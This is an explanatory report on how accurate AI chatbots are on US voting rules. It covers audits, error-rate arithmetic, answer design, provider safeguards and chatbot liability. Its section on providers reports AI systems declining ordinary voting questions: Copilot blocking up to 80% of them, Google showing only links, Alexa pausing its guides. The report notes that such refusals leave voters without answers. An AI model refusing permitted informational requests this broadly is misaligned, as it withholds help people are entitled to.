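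The benefit of knowing about an AI's failures varied between tasks, depending on how obvious the failures already were and whether people could correct them. For instance, knowing that an AI confuses two bird species is most useful to someone who can tell them apart.

Cabrera and colleagues recommend short notes that people can act on, limited to common or serious failures, since people stop reading messages that appear all the time. The notes could cover topics from the June 2026 audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, such as questions about Ohio voters who have moved or witnesses for Minnesota's absentee ballots.

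A company should arguably fix any failure it knows about, but Cabrera and colleagues argue that AI systems are hard to repair and that fixing one fault can cause another. Their argument is weaker for a known error about a voting rule, because the company could show the official rule instead of the AI's version. A note makes more sense when testers know that a type of question is risky but have not found every error.

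### Making people think first

Designers can also slow people down with measures that psychologists call "cognitive forcing functions". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and having a doctor consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. An AI system might make users wait for its suggestion or give their own answer first.

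Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested measures of this kind on decisions about nutrition. People relied less on wrong AI suggestions with these measures than when they were only shown the AI's explanations. But they tended to like a design less the better they did with it, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. The measures may therefore help least for users who are most inclined to accept an answer without thought.

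People who answer a question before seeing advice can still adopt wrong advice. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, but people who then received unchanged advice on the logic questions still gave up their own answer for 56% of the wrong suggestions. Answering first may have helped somewhat, but the experiment can't rule this in or out because no group skipped that step. The hints, which also forced people to think, had clear drawbacks in the bean task. By the broadest measure, people given hints moved towards useful advice 67% of the time, compared with 91% when the advice stated a number. They also spent almost twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken to make their first estimate.

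A voter can't work out Arizona's current deadline by thinking harder, and asking her to answer first could backfire. If she remembers the old deadline and types it in, the chatbot's outdated answer will seem to confirm it.

### What would suit a voting answer

The aids that helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones mostly gave them evidence or showed them where to look. For the Phoenix voter's question, this suggests an answer that begins with a calendar date, Sunday, November 8, 2026, and names the state and the election. Below that, it would quote the county recorder's sentence giving the deadline and link to the page that contains it.

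None of the experiments above tested this design on voting questions. Its parts have different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Part of the answer | Closest experimental evidence | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the exact official page | Links to mostly accurate pages improved discrimination (Kim and colleagues) | That an exact page works better than an election office's home page |
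| The rule in the office's own words | People with short excerpts caught most errors, and did so faster than with a full article (Irons and colleagues) | That voters would read the excerpt unprompted |
| The election and the state or county | People accepted fewer wrong answers that visibly contradicted themselves (Kim and colleagues) | That voters would notice the wrong year or place |
| A note that the rule has changed | Notes about an AI's weaknesses and corrections of specific claims both helped (Cabrera and colleagues; Spearing and colleagues) | That the benefit extends to voting rules |

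The excerpt belongs in the answer itself because so few people open links. If a quarter of voters open the page, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and they catch 80% of errors, about the rate for Irons and colleagues' paragraphs, then 20% of all errors are caught. If half of voters read an excerpt on the screen and catch errors at the same rate, the total rises to 40%. The second scenario is hypothetical, and both assume that the page is right.

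That assumption fails for many outdated answers. Irons and colleagues took their excerpts from the article that established the correct answer, but a chatbot may take its excerpt from a county page about the 2022 election. The excerpt would then match the wrong answer. The election's name and date are included so that readers can see when a page is about a different election, so they should come from the official page. If the AI fills them in, it may attach "November 2026" to the old rule. Li and Aral's results with invalid links suggest that many readers would find such a label reassuring.

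When the system finds no current page, it could say so and give the county's phone number. Blanchard and colleagues list explicit statements that no source data exist as one of the cues that have changed people's behaviour, but they doubt that organisations would make such statements voluntarily. The closest experiment in their review used AI-generated profiles of imaginary customers, so the effect on voters is unknown.

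A confidence percentage or an AI-written argument that the deadline is correct would be a poor addition. The percentage can be high even when the answer relies on an outdated rule, and the argument may be just as persuasive when the date is wrong.

For questions about accepted ID, one quoted sentence isn't enough, so the answer should show the state's full list or link directly to it.

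## Is an error rate that is acceptable in ordinary search safe for voting information?

Google's AI Overviews got 9% of Oumi's trivia questions wrong, and many people would accept that rate in everyday searches. There are four arguments against accepting it for voting: losing a vote is worse than getting a piece of trivia wrong, voters discover the error too late, they usually need more than one right answer, and a single wrong fact can reach everyone in a district.

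### Why voting answers may need a lower error rate

The more an error costs, the lower the error rate must be to keep the average cost the same. In the invented prices used earlier, a wrong closing time costs a diner $5 and a wrong deadline costs a voter $500. If nobody catches any errors, a 9% error rate costs the diner an average of 45 cents per answer. To keep the voter's average cost that low, no more than 0.09% of answers about deadlines could be wrong, or about one in 1,100. The $500 is a guess, but even if a wrong deadline cost only ten times as much as a wrong closing time, the limit would be 0.9%.

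Discovering errors late also stops people from learning from them. The Brennan Center describes how someone who submits their details to a misleading website may believe they have registered to vote, then learn at the polling place that they haven't and that the deadline has passed. A voter may have to wait until the next election to use the lesson, and by then both the rule and the chatbot may have changed.

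Voters may also need to know how to register, where to vote, what ID to bring, when to return a mail ballot and how to fix a problem with it. If each answer has the same error rate *e* and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in five answers is

1 − (1 − *e*)^5

| Error rate per answer | Chance of at least one error in five answers |
|---|---|
| 9% | 38% |
| 5.9% | 26% |
| 1% | 5% |
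| 0.2% | 1% |

The 38% is easy to misread because it counts harmless errors as well as serious ones, applies the error rate for trivia to voting questions, and assumes that errors in the five answers are independent. If the five answers were always all right or all wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 9%. In the June audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, errors clustered on a few complicated or recently changed rules, so a voter with five simple questions probably runs a much lower risk than one who has just moved within Ohio.

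### One mistake repeated across a district

A chatbot can give the same wrong deadline to everyone who asks, so its mistake can mislead far more people than a neighbour's would. In August 2024, the top election officials of five states wrote to Elon Musk about Grok, the chatbot on his platform X. According to ABC News' *Social platform X edits AI chatbot after election officials warn* (2024), they complained that Grok had produced false information about state ballot deadlines shortly after Joe Biden left the presidential race.

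An average error rate doesn't show whether mistakes are spread evenly or concentrated in a few places. Suppose that 10,000 people in each of 100 counties ask a chatbot about a deadline, and that 5.9% of the answers are misleading. If the errors are independent, almost every county will have between 540 and 640 people with a misleading answer. If the chatbot instead has the wrong deadline for six counties, all 10,000 people who ask in each of those counties will get a misleading answer, and nobody in the other 94 will. The total is about the same, but the concentrated errors are far more likely to affect the result of a local election.

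Shared mistakes are also easier to find and fix than scattered ones, which may never form a pattern that anyone notices. A county clerk who takes 50 calls about the same wrong date will probably realize they share a source, and one correction can then help everyone who asks later.

Real chatbots fall between these extremes. De la Fuente and colleagues found that the same model sometimes got an issue right in one answer and wrong in another. But all six models, in at least one language, gave Pennsylvania's outdated rule about dating the envelope, so voters could have received the same error from competing products.

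Incorrect voting information reached large audiences before chatbots existed. *What Do I Need to Vote?* (White, Nathan and Faller, 2014) reports that after a Pennsylvania judge suspended the state's voter ID law in October 2012, television advertisements about the requirement continued to air, and a large Spanish-language billboard about it stayed up beside a Philadelphia highway for weeks.

### How many voters would be misled?

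To estimate how many people a given error rate would mislead, suppose that *N* voters ask one question each:

misled voters = *N* × *m* × (1 − *c* × *s*)

Here *m* is the share of answers that could mislead a voter, *c* is the share of voters who check, and *s* is the share of checks on misleading answers that reveal the error. Suppose a million voters receive answers, 5.9% of the answers are misleading, half of voters check, and 80% of checks on misleading answers reveal the error. Then 59,000 people receive a misleading answer. Checking reveals the error to 23,600 of them, and about 35,000 remain misled.

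The 5.9% comes from the audit that Gardner reports. The million is a round number, and the two figures for checking are assumptions. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Voters who remain misled |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35,400 |
| Nobody checks | 59,000 |
| 10% of voters check | 54,300 |
| 90% of voters check | 16,500 |
| Only 40% of checks work | 47,200 |
| 1% of answers are misleading | 6,000 |
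| 0.1% of answers are misleading | 600 |
| Each voter asks five questions | 165,000 |

Even a campaign that persuaded 90% of voters to check would only roughly halve the number who are misled. Cutting misleading answers to 1% would reduce that number by five-sixths, even if voters checked no more often than before. The starting assumption that half of voters check is also generous, given how rarely people click on sources. The assumed share of checks that catch the error would be too high when the error is an outdated rule that old county pages still repeat.

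The last row is the number of voters who failed to catch at least one misleading answer, assuming all answers and checks are independent. If the same half of voters check every time and the other half never do, the total is still about 160,000, but more than four-fifths of that total are people who never check.

The 5.9% figure may overstate the error rate that the average user faces. Gardner reports that Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors in the audit. ChatGPT did better, and far more people use it (44% of US adults, according to a Pew figure quoted by States United). An average weighted by each product's number of users would therefore probably be lower. But people who use one of the weaker products face a much greater risk than the average indicates.

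Not everyone who is misled will lose their vote, because some people will never act on the answer and others will get a second chance. If we also assume that one in ten of the 35,400 misled people lost their vote, the loss would be about 3,500 votes, or 0.35% of the million voters. Nobody has measured the actual share.

The effect on an election result would be smaller still, because lost votes for opposing candidates partly cancel out. If the 3,500 people would have split 55% to 45%, the margin would change by about 350 votes. That could decide a very close race, but rarely a large one. People wrongly kept from voting are harmed even if the result stays the same. This harm would fall more heavily on younger voters. In the poll covered by *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 21% of voters under 35 planned to seek information from chatbots, compared with 8% of those over 65.

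### Harmless errors and second chances

One argument for tolerating some errors is that many do no damage. In the audit Gardner reports on, more than half of the outdated or inaccurate voting answers were not among the 5.9% that could mislead a voter.

Some errors make people more careful than they need to be. A Pennsylvanian who believes that a missing date will disqualify her mail ballot will make sure to write the date, which does her no harm. The outdated Arizona deadline is more dangerous because people who believe it will think they have more time than they do.

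A registration deadline that is too early can also lead someone to miss voting. Suppose a chatbot says that registration closes on October 6 in a state where voters can register until Election Day. A voter who reads this in September registers early, but one who reads it on October 20 may conclude that it is too late and stay home. Chatbots made this kind of error in the 2024 test when they denied that Nevada had same-day registration. Francisco Aguilar, Nevada's secretary of state, took part in the testing and told PBS that the false information scared him. Because the harm depends on when someone asks, auditors cannot judge how serious such an error is from the text alone.

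AI answers that make voting rules sound stricter than they are can discourage people from voting. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘Scary’: Officials concerned for role AI can play in elections*, one model's answer implied that people recently released from prison had to go through an extensive process to regain their voting rights. Nevada restores those rights automatically on release.

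The election system can repair some of the remaining errors, as long as the voter turns up.

| What the AI answer gets wrong | Possible repair | When the repair fails |
|---|---|---|
| Registration deadline too late | Same-day registration | The state closes registration before Election Day |
| Wrong polling place | A poll worker redirects the voter or offers a provisional ballot | The polls are about to close, or the state rejects ballots cast in the wrong place |
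| Says that no ID is needed | A provisional ballot, or a trip home for the ID | The voter cannot show ID in time |
| Deadline for fixing a signature too late | None after the real deadline | Always |
| Says that it is too late to register | Correct information from someone else | The voter believes the answer and stays home |

These repairs do least for people who give up before reaching an election office or polling place, where somebody could have corrected them.

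### People who would otherwise look nothing up

A chatbot that makes a few errors may still leave voters better informed than they would otherwise be. White and colleagues cite a 2012 Pew survey in which 52% of registered voters in states without a voter ID law wrongly believed they needed ID. Even a fairly unreliable source could help voters who start with that belief.

Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested whether BallotBot, a chatbot that provides information for voters, helps people who know less. Participants with access to it answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. Less-informed participants also felt that getting information took less effort. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether people reported voting. The experiment supports the idea that AI can spread political knowledge, but it does not show that AI gives voters correct deadlines.

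Whether a chatbot helps overall depends on what its users would have done without it. Suppose that 1% of people who consult an official source end up with a misleading answer, compared with 20% of those who rely on memory or guesswork. Both numbers are invented. If a share *r* of chatbot users would otherwise have gone to the official source, the share with a false belief would have been

0.01*r* + 0.20(1 − *r*)

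This equals 5.9% when *r* is about 74%. The chatbot leaves its users better informed on average if *r* is lower than that, but worse informed if it is higher, because it then mostly replaces a better source. None of the audits covered what people would have used instead, so we don't yet know whether *r* is above or below 74% for real voters.

### How often election officials are wrong

White and colleagues' field experiment provides the best measurement of a human alternative to AI answers. On September 4, 2012, they emailed nearly every local election office in 48 states, and they analysed the results from 46. Half of the 6,825 offices in their main list received a question about voter ID laws that ended, "What do I need to do to vote?" The others received a simpler question about whether people have to vote in the primary to be allowed to vote in the general election.

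Research assistants compared each reply about ID with the state's law on the day of the email. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Response to the voter ID question | Share of delivered emails | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Full and accurate | 36% | 53% |
| Accurate, but too general or too narrow | 12% | 18% |
| Did not answer the question | 16% | 24% |
| Accuracy unclear | 3% | 4% |
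| Inaccurate | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| No reply | 32% | – |

Officials often gave no information to voters who emailed them, but their replies were seldom false. Even if every reply of unclear accuracy was wrong, only about 5% of replies would have been false. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 12% of chatbots' English answers were inaccurate or outdated, but 71% were accurate and complete, about twice the share of voters' emails to officials that received a full and accurate reply.

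The comparison is rough because White and colleagues asked one broad question, while the chatbot audit used 150 questions in states chosen partly for their changing rules. The researchers also judged completeness differently, and an official might answer better by phone than by email. The officials' figures are also 14 years old.

Whether emailing an official is safer than asking a chatbot depends on what people do when they get no answer. A voter who gets no reply knows she still needs an answer and can call the office, while a voter with a false answer has no reason to call. But some people will give up after an unanswered email. About 49% of the emails brought either no reply or one that did not answer the question. If roughly 23% of the people in that position ended up as badly off as someone with a false answer, emailing an official would do as much harm as a chatbot with 12% false answers,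 leaving incomplete answers aside.

White and colleagues report that nearly all of the officials' replies to the simple factual question about primaries were accurate, although about a quarter of these emails received no reply. It is therefore hard to excuse an AI system's errors on such questions by pointing to human error, even if the system explains complicated rules more fully than a busy clerk does.

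Human help is also unequal. Emails about voter ID received a reply 70.5% of the time when the sender had a name like Greg Walsh and 64.8% of the time when he had a name like José Martinez. Replies to senders with Latino names were also less likely to be fully accurate. The researchers wrote all the emails in English, so this is a different problem from chatbots' weaker answers in Spanish. They found no such bias in places under special federal supervision to prevent discrimination in elections.

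### Official websites and ordinary search

There is no comparable error rate for official websites, because the voting audits use these sites as the answer key. States United gives a good reason for trusting them. The office that publishes a registration deadline usually also administers it, so changes should appear there first. States United also acknowledges that state sites vary in quality and can contain errors. Where an office publishes little, a chatbot may not be a safe substitute. Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) warns that when official sources are missing, AI systems produce authoritative-sounding answers from whatever else they have found.

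The voting audits also did not measure what people would have learned from an ordinary list of search results. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, argues in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that AI tools must be compared with existing search options, which were never perfectly useful or neutral. The chatbots in that test debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and one expert said a teacher would be ecstatic if students did as well with a search engine.

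A similar score on registration deadlines would be alarming, because a current official page usually settles a question about a deadline, whereas evaluating propaganda takes judgement and the evidence may be scattered or disputed. Researchers could give similar voters the same questions, with an AI answer for half of them and only links for the other half, and then score what each voter believed at the end, including those who gave up. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a plan to compare the project's own tool, VoteMate, with leading AI models on accuracy, neutrality and willingness to answer, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

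### Has an AI answer cost anyone a vote?

None of the audits, official warnings or news reports cited here identifies a voter who lost a vote because of an AI answer, in either 2024 or November 2026. The warnings are based on tests. In 2024, for example, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, advised people not to rely on chatbots for voting information after some gave her office wrong registration deadlines and made errors about polling locations, according to Legal Newsline's *Attorney General warns against relying on AI chatbots for voting information*. In the Grok episode, the chatbot gave false answers on a public platform, but the report of the officials' letter mentions no voter who acted on them.

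In the best-known election incident involving AI in 2024, voters received calls with an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice before New Hampshire's primary. ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026) reports that David Scanlan, the state's secretary of state, still uses the episode to urge voters to get information from officials. The calls were meant to deceive voters, whereas a chatbot that gives an old deadline misleads people who came to it with a question.

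The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no one has been harmed. A voter who stays home because a chatbot said registration had closed leaves no record of the reason. If an election office rejects a ballot because the voter fixed the signature too late, its records may show the late correction but not where the voter got the deadline. The voter may not know that the chatbot was wrong, or may be embarrassed to admit relying on it. Voter hotlines are more likely to uncover such cases, but someone would have to ask callers where they got their information.

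Poll workers and reporters would probably have noticed if a popular chatbot had sent thousands of people in one county to vote on the wrong day, so the lack of reports is some evidence against errors that large. It is much weaker evidence against errors that affected a few hundred people spread over many states. An election office could learn more by asking everyone whose ballot it rejects, and everyone who casts a provisional ballot, which sources they used. It would also need to ask other voters for comparison, since many people whose ballots count will have used chatbots too. These surveys would still miss people who stayed home.

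### Three meanings of "safe enough"

People who disagree about whether AI answers are safe for voters are often applying different standards. Wack uses a relative standard, comparing AI answers with existing search, and Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia, takes a similar view. By this standard, an AI answer is good enough if the voter would otherwise have done worse, so the accuracy required depends on the alternative. If the alternative is guesswork, 90% accuracy may be plenty, but if it is officials' email replies, false answers would have to fall to about 1%. This standard reflects what voters actually do, but it also lets a provider choose a weak alternative for the comparison.

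Another approach is to limit how many people are left misled. Proof News and its partners in the AI Democracy Projects argued in 2024 for judging models in settings such as voting, where errors have clear social consequences, but they did not propose a maximum error rate. Suppose regulators or election officials allowed no more than one in 1,000 people who ask a question to remain misled. If nobody checked, at most 0.1% of answers could be misleading. If checks caught 40% of the errors, as in the population calculation, the limit would be about 0.17%, close to the 0.2% at which the earlier voter could reasonably stop checking. The audited rate of 5.9% is about 35 times the 0.17% limit.

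A limit this low is hard to test. By the rule of three, an auditor would need about 3,000 independent answers, with none misleading, to be reasonably sure that the rate of misleading answers was below 0.1%. A national average could still hide a wrong deadline in one county, so checking a fixed limit on harm would require separate tests for individual places and for recently changed rules.

The strictest standard allows no avoidable errors on a short list of facts, such as election dates, registration deadlines, polling places, accepted ID and the deadline for fixing a ballot. Page Gardner, who founded Innovating for the Public Good, comes close to this view in saying that AI systems that can't get simple facts straight "should not be in the business of providing them." Aguilar was similarly strict, telling the Las Vegas Review-Journal, "Scary is when one person is dissuaded from voting."

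| Standard | Supporters | What it implies for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the alternative | Wack, Velez | Anything from roughly 80% to 99%, depending on the alternative |
| Harm below a fixed rate | AI Democracy Projects, without a number | 99.8% to 99.9% free of misleading errors, if one misled voter in 1,000 is the limit |
| No avoidable error on a short list | Gardner and, in spirit, Aguilar | 100% whenever a current official answer is available |

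The strictest standard rules out only avoidable errors, which partly answers the objection that nobody meets it. Even election officials gave 23 inaccurate replies out of 2,162 to the voter ID question, official pages can be wrong, and no system can prove that it will never make a mistake. If a chatbot gives a deadline from an older page when the county's current page is right, the error is avoidable, but repeating a wrong deadline from the county's own page is not an avoidable error.

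A system can also meet this standard without knowing every answer. In States United's second test, ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88.2% of its answers about the nearest polling place, but in only 33.6% of answers to other questions. States United says this is because an AI platform that doesn't know a voter's address has to send her to the official lookup tool. A referral is less convenient than a direct answer, but much less likely to send her to the wrong polling place.

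Refusing too readily can also harm voters, since people who get no answer may not look further. Sometimes a chatbot can help without guessing by asking a question. Kris Warner, West Virginia's secretary of state, told ABC News that he worries about voters who ask about Harrison County without naming the state, because seven other states also have a Harrison County. A chatbot that guesses may give a West Virginia voter an accurate answer for Texas, an error it could avoid by asking which state the voter means.

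For facts on the short list, the relative standard is nearly as demanding as the strict one. A provider that can find the official deadline can show it instead of its own version, so an unanswered email or a voter's guess is no longer the right comparison. Where no current official answer exists, or the question calls for a longer explanation, some errors are unavoidable and comparing AI with the voter's real alternatives makes more sense. A 9% error rate may be acceptable by that comparison for a general explanation of how states count votes, but it is much too high for a voter's ballot return deadline.

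## What do AI providers do so that voters need not catch errors themselves?

AI providers have tried four ways to keep wrong voting answers from reaching voters: declining to answer, referring people to election officials, giving the model official data, and building a separate tool that uses only official text. Each approach leaves the voter with a different task.

| Approach | Example | What the voter still has to do |
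|---|---|---|
| Refuse, or show only links | Google's election searches in February 2026 | Find the answer on another site |
| Refer people to officials | The voting-information banner in Claude | Follow the link, and believe it over the chatbot |
| Supply official data | Democracy Works' data in ChatGPT | Notice when an answer leaves something out or didn't use the data |
| Restrict the tool to official text | BallotBot | Look elsewhere when the text doesn't cover the question |

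### Refusing to answer

In 2024, Google restricted election answers in its Gemini chatbot and in AI Overviews, saying that users depend on it for reliable and up-to-date information. By September 2025, its AI summaries were answering basic voting questions again. Around February 2, 2026, Google switched to bare lists of links, each under the line "Here are top web results for exploring this topic."

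States United was in the middle of its second test and could compare the two formats.

| | Written summary | Links only |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 224.5 words | 9 words |
| Average number of links | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Mentioned a state election website | 55.6% | 0% |

The change removed the sentences that told voters where to start, along with any false ones. The drop to 0% exaggerates the loss because a list has no text in which to recommend a site. The lists still contained an average of 1.6 to 1.9 links to state government pages, but voters had to pick them out of nearly ten links.

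Google applied the change unevenly. Summaries came back on several days in February, and the researchers' spot checks suggested that summaries on other topics remained throughout. When the researchers asked Google AI why, its reply mentioned accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search more "monetizable". A chatbot's account of its maker's motives is weak evidence of them, though States United treats the reply as an admission by Google.

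Voters could also get around the restriction without meaning to, by switching from Google's default search to AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. In a quick test in June, Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found that the default search still left out AI content on elections, while AI Mode and Gemini answered questions about them.

An earlier test in Germany found uneven refusals. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that researchers collected almost 600,000 answers from four AI models before three state elections in 2024. Microsoft's Copilot blocked about 35% of election questions in August and about 80% after the researchers told Microsoft about the gaps. It blocked questions about the election process far more reliably than questions about parties or candidates, some of which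 it blocked only 2% of the time.

When Copilot answered, about 5% to 10% of its answers contained clear factual errors. If it blocked 80% of questions, only about 1% to 2% of all questions would have led to a false answer, compared with about 3% to 6.5% at the earlier blocking rate. But 80 people in 100 would have received no answer, including most of those who would otherwise have received a correct one.

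In the same test, the Gemini chatbot blocked election questions very effectively, but the developer version of the model answered them. Between 45% and 60% of those answers were inaccurate. Google had put the safeguard in its app, not in the model, so the safeguard did not protect people using other companies' apps built on Gemini.

Amazon made a narrower refusal when it paused Alexa's voter guides after questions from The Washington Post. The company told Schaul and Duncan that Alexa draws on established sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia, but Alexa had listed Chuck Schumer's Senate seat in New York as up for election in 2026. The pause stopped such errors but also removed correct guides. Such refusals affect many people, since two in five Americans surveyed by the National Conference on Citizenship said they had used AI to look up election information.

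### Sending voters to officials

A chatbot can refer voters to another source instead of answering or in addition to answering. If it only tells a voter to use the county's lookup tool, it can't give a wrong polling place. But when it gives a polling place and suggests checking it, the voter still has to catch any error.

In States United's second test, ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 39.4% of all its answers, but in 88.2% of those about the nearest polling place, most of which included a direct link. Google's written summaries mentioned a state site in every answer about the nearest polling place and in half of the others. Answers about candidates were the most often incomplete, yet hardly any linked directly to a state election site. The systems evidently can refer people to officials, but they do it mainly when they cannot answer the question themselves, as with polling places.

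Providers can also put the referral outside the answer. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that appears when people ask Claude about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots. The banner links to TurboVote, Democracy Works' voter service, and the sample version includes a warning that Claude's own information may be out of date. States United recommends such banners because they don't depend on the model getting the facts right and would remain after a change like Google's.

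But a banner leaves the wrong answer on the screen. Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots usually included a warning or a link to a state tool in their voter guides, often underneath hundreds of words that were partly wrong. Jevin West, the University of Washington researcher, called the separate links in ChatGPT and Claude a step in the right direction. He also said people should verify with official sources, "but that's not where consumers are going." Anthropic's update doesn't include the number of people who click the banner. If people click it as rarely as they click other links in AI answers, it will help few of those given a wrong date.

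After the five state officials complained about Grok in a public letter in 2024, X also changed the chatbot to direct people with election questions to Vote.gov, a federal website. X made that change in response to one election. By June 2026, Bernard could find no clear election policy at xAI, which developed Grok.

### Putting official data into the answer

Before the 2026 midterms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google arranged to use voting information from Democracy Works. The non-profit collects rules, dates and voting locations from state and local offices. It also reviews and standardizes the material, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026).

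A maintained database can hold one current entry for each rule and place, whereas a web search may return a county page from 2022. The chatbot has to recognise a voting question, identify the state or address it concerns, request the matching entry and write an answer from it. When the law changes, Democracy Works can update the entry, and the next voter who asks should get the new rule without anyone retraining the model.

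Democracy Works (2026) says its data include voting locations, ballot information and ID requirements, and that it monitors changes such as a polling place moved in an emergency on Election Day. The data cover local elections only in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people, so a voter who asks about a local election in a smaller town may still get an answer from the open web.

Errors can enter at several points even if a company uses the data as intended:

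| Step | How a voter could still get a wrong or incomplete answer |
|---|---|
| An office reports a rule or location | The office makes a mistake or reports a change late |
| Democracy Works standardises it | An unusual exception doesn't fit the standard form |
| The chatbot requests the entry | It fails to recognise the question and answers from memory or a web search |
| The chatbot chooses the place | It assumes the wrong county or district |
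| The model writes the answer | It leaves out a condition, as with Utah's fallback for missing ID digits |

This list is an inference from how such systems work and from errors auditors have found in ordinary AI answers. The third step matters a lot for the Phoenix voter. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the data cover registration, deadlines, voting locations and "other election requirements", but it doesn't say whether the deadlines include the one for fixing a ballot signature. If they don't, ChatGPT could give her an official registration deadline and, in the next sentence, an outdated signature deadline from the web.

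Anthropic asked its models more than 600 questions about the midterms to see how often they would search the web. Opus 4.7 searched for 92% of the questions and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. The company concludes that users are "consistently routed to up-to-date information," but a search can also return an outdated page. In the June audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 with web search on gave accurate and complete answers to no more than 66% of the English questions. The two tests used different questions, but the gap suggests that getting a model to search is easier than getting it to answer accurately and completely.

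### What The Washington Post's test can show about the data

Schaul and Duncan write that the partnerships "did not prevent significant errors" in the voter guides they collected. That fairly describes what voters received, but it may be weak evidence about the data, because some or all of the guides may date from before the chatbots had it. Anthropic said on October 14 that its integration would arrive later that month, OpenAI announced on October 20 that its own was live, and the Post published its results in October too.

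The test also covered more than the companies had promised. The worst errors concerned congressional districts and candidates, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly described help with the practical side of voting. For example, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) says that answers to questions about voting logistics will come directly from the database. Democracy Works' data include ballot information, which a system that knows the voter's address could use to avoid naming the wrong district. It is unclear whether a request for a complete voter guide would trigger that lookup.

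In their replies to The Post, the two companies gave no error rate for answers built on the data. The project Gardner describes was to collect answers until Election Day, so its final report could compare ChatGPT's errors on the same questions before and after October 20. It could also check answers in Spanish, since OpenAI says the integration works across languages.

Google had changed its position again by autumn. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Laurie Richardson, its vice-president for trust and safety, announced tools with official data in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) also lists AI Overviews among the places where voters would find the information. So by November, the links-only format that States United recorded in February was probably no longer Google's general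 approach.

ChatGPT, Claude and Google all rely on Democracy Works, so if it has a wrong date for a county, all three could repeat it, and a voter who compares them will find that they agree. But one correction should also fix all three, which is much harder when each chatbot has picked up the mistake from a different web page.

Such arrangements can also lapse. Perplexity ran an election hub with Democracy Works data in November 2024, but Bernard found it inactive in June 2026. Local elections and rule changes also happen between midterms, so a chatbot that has the data only in the autumn of an election year will have to search the web for this information the rest of the time.

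Special treatment of election questions affects few conversations. In a sample of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, roughly 1,300 (about 0.51%) concerned elections or voting. A slower or more expensive process for those questions would hardly change the service as a whole.

### A chatbot that reads only the voter guide

The most restrictive approach is to confine the chatbot to an official document. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested this in *BallotBot* with 1,463 California voters in October 2024. The BallotBot chatbot used a small version of GPT-4o and retrieved its material from the state's official voter guide, which explains each ballot measure.

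The researchers assigned each participant to one of three measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half could consult BallotBot and half the guide itself, both embedded in the survey page. Participants then answered five multiple-choice questions and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. The answers to two basic questions were in the first page or two of the guide's text on the measure, while three in-depth questions required reading further.

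The BallotBot figures here come from adding the published effects to the averages for the guide group.

| | Official guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth questions answered wrongly | 24.3% | 10.6% |
| Basic questions answered wrongly | 17.9% | 18.8% |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Time per basic question | 53 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Correct answers a week later, without either source | 66.2% | 65.9% |

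BallotBot more than halved the errors on questions whose answers were deep in the text. It made no clear difference to accuracy on basic questions, and people took slightly longer to answer them with the chatbot. A voter who wants one date from the top of an official page may therefore gain little from having an AI read it.

People with BallotBot were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong in-depth answer. This may be because they gave fewer wrong answers, rather than because they were better at judging which answers were right. Wrong answers fell by about the same proportion, and average confidence did not change.

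The benefits were gone a week later, when the two groups did equally well on a quiz without their sources. About a fifth of participants had dropped out by then. After the election, Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on whether people said they had voted or on how they had voted. People with BallotBot spent about 20 seconds longer on a question of their own choosing, but were no more likely to report finding the answer.

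BallotBot gave no answer in 746 of 6,805 exchanges (11%), often because the guide it was restricted to did not contain the information. For a voter, this is better than an invented answer, provided that she knows where to go next. BallotBot's standard message suggested only trying another query or topic. A tool for voting deadlines could give the county's phone number instead.

The trial compared BallotBot with the guide, not with ordinary ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how many errors the restriction prevented. The questions were about the content of ballot measures, which doesn't change after the state prints the guide. But deadlines and polling places can change, and a chatbot confined to an official page will keep repeating that page's information after it goes out of date.

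Stanford University describes a similar tool based on data from Ballotpedia, a non-profit encyclopedia of US politics. In an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas in 2024, users rated the tool as accurate and unbiased and reported a stronger intention to vote than people who used their preferred source. People are poor at judging AI answers by reading them, so these ratings do not measure the tool's accuracy.

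### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

If a provider's safeguards fail, the voter bears the loss unless the law places some of it on the company. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistakes is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case in which the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds on bereavement fares. As Blanchard and colleagues explain, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

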